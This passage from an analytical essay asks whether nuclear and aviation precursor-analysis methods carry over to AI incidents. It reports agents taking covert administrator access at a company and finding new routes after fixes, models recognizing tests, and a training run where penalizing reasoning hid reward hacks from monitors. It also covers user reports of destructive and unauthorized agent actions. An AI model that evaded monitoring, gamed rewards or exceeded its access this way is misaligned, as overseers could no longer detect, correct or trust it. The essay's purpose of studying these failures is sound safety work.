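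Nobody can calculate the conditional probability of an accident that hasn't been defined. Kroll and colleagues reject questions about disasters from hypothetical future AI because they think such questions distract from the risks of real systems. This seems too strict. The Reactor Safety Study estimated the risk of a meltdown before Three Mile Island, and it was useful even though later estimates differed. But its engineers could calculate when fuel would melt, and nobody has a comparable theory of how an AI system might take control of a company or a government.

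A more practical approach is to define a smaller accident that comes earlier on many paths to a larger one. One candidate is an agent having administrator access to a company's systems without the company's knowledge. Analysts could then ask how close an event came to that condition, without predicting what the agent would do next.

By this definition, the takeover of OpenAI's package service would be an accident rather than a precursor, because agents had been running commands there for about a week before the company found out. It would count as an accident even though it did little damage, just as the NRC would count core damage as the accident even if no radiation escaped.

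The definition would not solve the problem of accident paths missing from the models. The NRC's models still have gaps after decades of work. AI developers have had much less practice, and their systems change faster.

### The hazard does not react

A pump behaves the same way whether or not it is being inspected, but an AI model may not. Robinson has warned that models are getting better at recognizing tests, so they may fool their developers by behaving differently once they are in use. Kasneci and Kasneci argue more broadly that a model's good behavior under one form of oversight may not carry over to another with different tools, incentives or monitoring.

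A model may also be able to shape the record that investigators rely on. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, notes that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro can control its written reasoning better than any current model. Nobody knew this when Google released it, because the benchmark that measures this ability didn't exist yet. The ability doesn't mean that the model deceives anyone, but it does make a clean transcript weaker evidence, and Google's customers couldn't account for that at the time.

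Agents can also react to a fix by finding another route, as OpenAI's did within days of losing the first, whereas tightening the nut at Calvert Cliffs did not cause another to come loose.

Engineers have some experience with machines that behave differently when tested. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars recognized emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Engineers had designed this deception deliberately, so the case is not a close match for an AI model that picks up such behavior in training. Still, researchers had found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on the road, and AI developers can similarly compare a model's behavior in tests with its behavior in ordinary use.

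Current models can react only to a limited extent. A model normally starts each run with no memory of earlier ones, so it can't learn from an investigation unless the information reaches it through shared files, messages or later training. Later models may well train on published incident reports. Anthropic also found no attempts at concealment in its four incidents. These models therefore seem unlikely to have a long-term plan to stay hidden, but a model doesn't need one to recognize a test within a single run.

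A model's ability to recognize tests mainly makes favorable results less reliable. Passing a test is much weaker evidence about a model that can recognize it than about a pump. An attack on a real company's systems loses less of its value as evidence because it took place outside the test.

### A repair removes the cause

An engineer who changed the DC-10's door handle could push it again and see whether the door still closed wrongly. Training an AI model is a less certain repair, because it can remove the visible sign of a problem without fixing the problem.

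Google saw this happen by accident. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the results, in a passage that Cheng quotes. Over the course of training:

- Words related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning.
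- Features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common in the solutions.
- The share of reward hacks that the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Google compared this with a similar run in which the model's reasoning was no longer visible to the grader. In that run, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the beginning. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning hacking.

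If hacks increased by the same 26% as the features associated with them, unmentioned hacks became about four times as common. For every 100 hacks at the start, 11 went unmentioned and 89 were open. By the end there would have been 126 hacks, 46 unmentioned and 80 open. Someone who checked the repair by searching the reasoning for suspicious words would have thought that the problem had shrunk by more than half, when it had grown.

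The DC-10's door had a similar flaw. Forcing the handle shut also turned off the warning light. In Google's run, a single penalty left the hazard in place and weakened the alarm. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

The run was small and wasn't part of any released Google model, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere. It also shows only the effect of penalizing reasoning. Anthropic's later experiment rewarded Claude for accepting legitimate obstacles, and the resulting model scored better on a scale of biased reasoning. That is encouraging, but Google's accident is a reason to check whether harmful actions fell too, since a model's reasoning can look better while its conduct stays the same.

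Developers can also repair the model's environment, for example by removing impossible tasks or closing a network connection. These repairs are easier to verify and probably prevent most repetitions of the same incident, but they leave the model unchanged. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that AI companies moved quickly to impose restrictions after the summer's incidents, while the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with AI capabilities. A developer that relies only on containment may discover only when it fails that a dangerous tendency has survived.

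### The event arose in normal operation

The NRC collects its precursors from operating plants, so the yearly number is directly relevant to the risk of running them. Many well-known cases of AI misbehavior come from scenarios that researchers built to provoke it. Kasneci and Kasneci point out that these simulated stress tests do not show how common the behavior is in actual use.

The tests can still be useful. The loose nut at Calvert Cliffs also came to light in a test, and investigators had to fire foam at a wing panel to learn what had destroyed Columbia. These tests were informative because they reproduced events that happen in use, such as a backup pump having to start or foam hitting the wing. But a test in which an AI agent discovers an affair and can use it for blackmail may reproduce a situation that almost no real agent ever encounters.

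The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic are harder to classify because they took place during tests, but nobody had designed those tests to provoke an attack on a real company. The impossible tasks and the open connections were mistakes. People in ordinary workplaces often make similar mistakes, such as asking for things that can't be done or leaving passwords in files, so these incidents are probably better evidence about ordinary use than a staged blackmail scenario is.

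There is also some direct evidence from ordinary use. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* presents 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents, collected from public posts by users. An AI classifier sorted them by type and severity:

| Severity | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | 1,468 | 40.7% |
| Minor, with a recoverable loss | 1,373 | 38.1% |
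| Significant, with a real cost to recover | 618 | 17.1% |
| Severe, with irreversible or critical harm | 121 | 3.4% |
| Unrated | 27 | 0.7% |

The reports include 622 destructive actions and 237 cases of unauthorized access. Nobody has verified the reports, and a user may report misbehavior when an agent followed a badly worded instruction. "Unauthorized access" may also mean that an agent opened the wrong folder, which is much less serious than breaking into another company.

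The mix of severities suggests how selective the reports are. The collection has only about 12 negligible cases for every severe one, whereas Frank Bird, who interviewed workers, found 600 harmless incidents for every serious injury. Most people don't write a public post about an agent that nearly deleted something. The collection is reasonable evidence that agents do destructive and unauthorized things outside tests, but it has no denominator, so it can't be used to estimate a rate.

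### Who thinks the methods carry over

Robinson wants AI companies to copy the nuclear and aviation industries. He worked at OpenAI for three and a half years and oversaw the safety reports for 12 releases of advanced models. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*, he argued in The Atlantic that AI companies need careful planning and layers of redundant safeguards so that inevitable human errors don't lead to disaster. He blamed the recent mistakes on how quickly and flexibly people in the industry work. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) quotes him as writing that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", and he thinks this approach has to end.

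Aviation and nuclear power also learned much of what they know by trial and error, which makes the contrast less sharp. Kroll and colleagues quote a saying from aviation that "checklists are written in blood". Those industries do have a dependable way of turning each failure into a change that everyone adopts, but it took them decades to build.

Kroll and colleagues agree that safety science applies to AI, and they think it is a mistake to treat AI as so new that people must reinvent safety. But they would borrow different ideas from the field. Robinson's redundant safeguards resemble Reason's layers, a model they consider outdated. They would prefer to design systems without the dangerous point, and they expect little from adding filters and guardrails to a model. On this view, an agent with no internet access is safer than an agent with access and three monitors.

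They also give an example of relying on safety evidence from a system that was too different. Boeing argued to regulators that a new subsystem on the 737 MAX was safe because it had performed well on the KC-46, a military tanker. But the subsystem worked differently on the 737 MAX, and nobody told the pilots about the differences. An AI developer would make the same mistake by arguing that a model will be a safe agent because it has a good record as a chatbot.

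Many of the doubts about the nuclear analogy come from research on weapons and treaties. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and summarized the usual objections to the analogy. These are that AI has uses across the whole economy, is digital and hard to detect, and is changing quickly and unpredictably, that private groups play a large part in developing it, and that experts disagree about its risks.

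Some of these objections hardly matter for the study of near misses. AI may be hard for treaty inspectors to detect, for example, but developers can read their own logs. Rapid change and disagreement about risks matter much more, because they undermine the assumptions that the hazard will persist and that analysts know which accident they are trying to prevent.

Hatz replies to the critics that an analogy can be useful even when the technologies differ, because we can learn from why a nuclear policy would fail for AI. The argument applies quite well to event trees. A developer who tries to draw one for an AI incident will soon find out which barriers nobody has measured, which is useful even if the final probability is meaningless.

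In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) write that much of the AI safety community sees the incidents of 2026 mainly as failures of alignment and expects alignment to become harder as agents learn to reason covertly. This raises a deeper doubt, because methods designed for hazards that don't react would then become less reliable just as the hazard grows. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves look for a middle ground between this community and cybersecurity specialists.

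The two sides are partly talking about different methods. Calculating a single probability of disaster depends on nearly all of the six assumptions. AI developers can already find a mechanism, check which other systems share it and close the route to harm, because this work depends on relatively few of them.

| Assumption | In engineering | For AI | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hazard persists | Usually true for years, though individual parts vary | Very strong for copies of one model, uncertain for its successors | Treat one event as evidence about every copy, and repeat the scenario on each new model |
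| Barriers fail independently | Often false, but analysts can adjust using records of joint failures | Doubtful when the same model acts and monitors | Measure joint failures, and include barriers that don't rely on a model's judgment |
| The accident and its path are known in advance | Largely true for core damage, with some paths missing | False for catastrophe, partly true for narrower losses | Define an earlier condition, such as hidden administrator access, and measure closeness to that |
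| The hazard does not react | True for equipment, false for sabotage | Doubtful, because models can recognize tests and agents can find other routes | Give clean test results less weight, and compare them with behavior in ordinary use |
| A repair removes the cause | Engineers can often check by testing the part again | Uncertain for training, easier to check for changes to the environment | Judge a repair by the model's actions rather than its written reasoning |
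| The event arose in normal operation | True for most nuclear precursors | False for staged tests, partly true for the incidents of 2026 | Use staged tests to show what is possible, and records of real use to estimate how often it happens |
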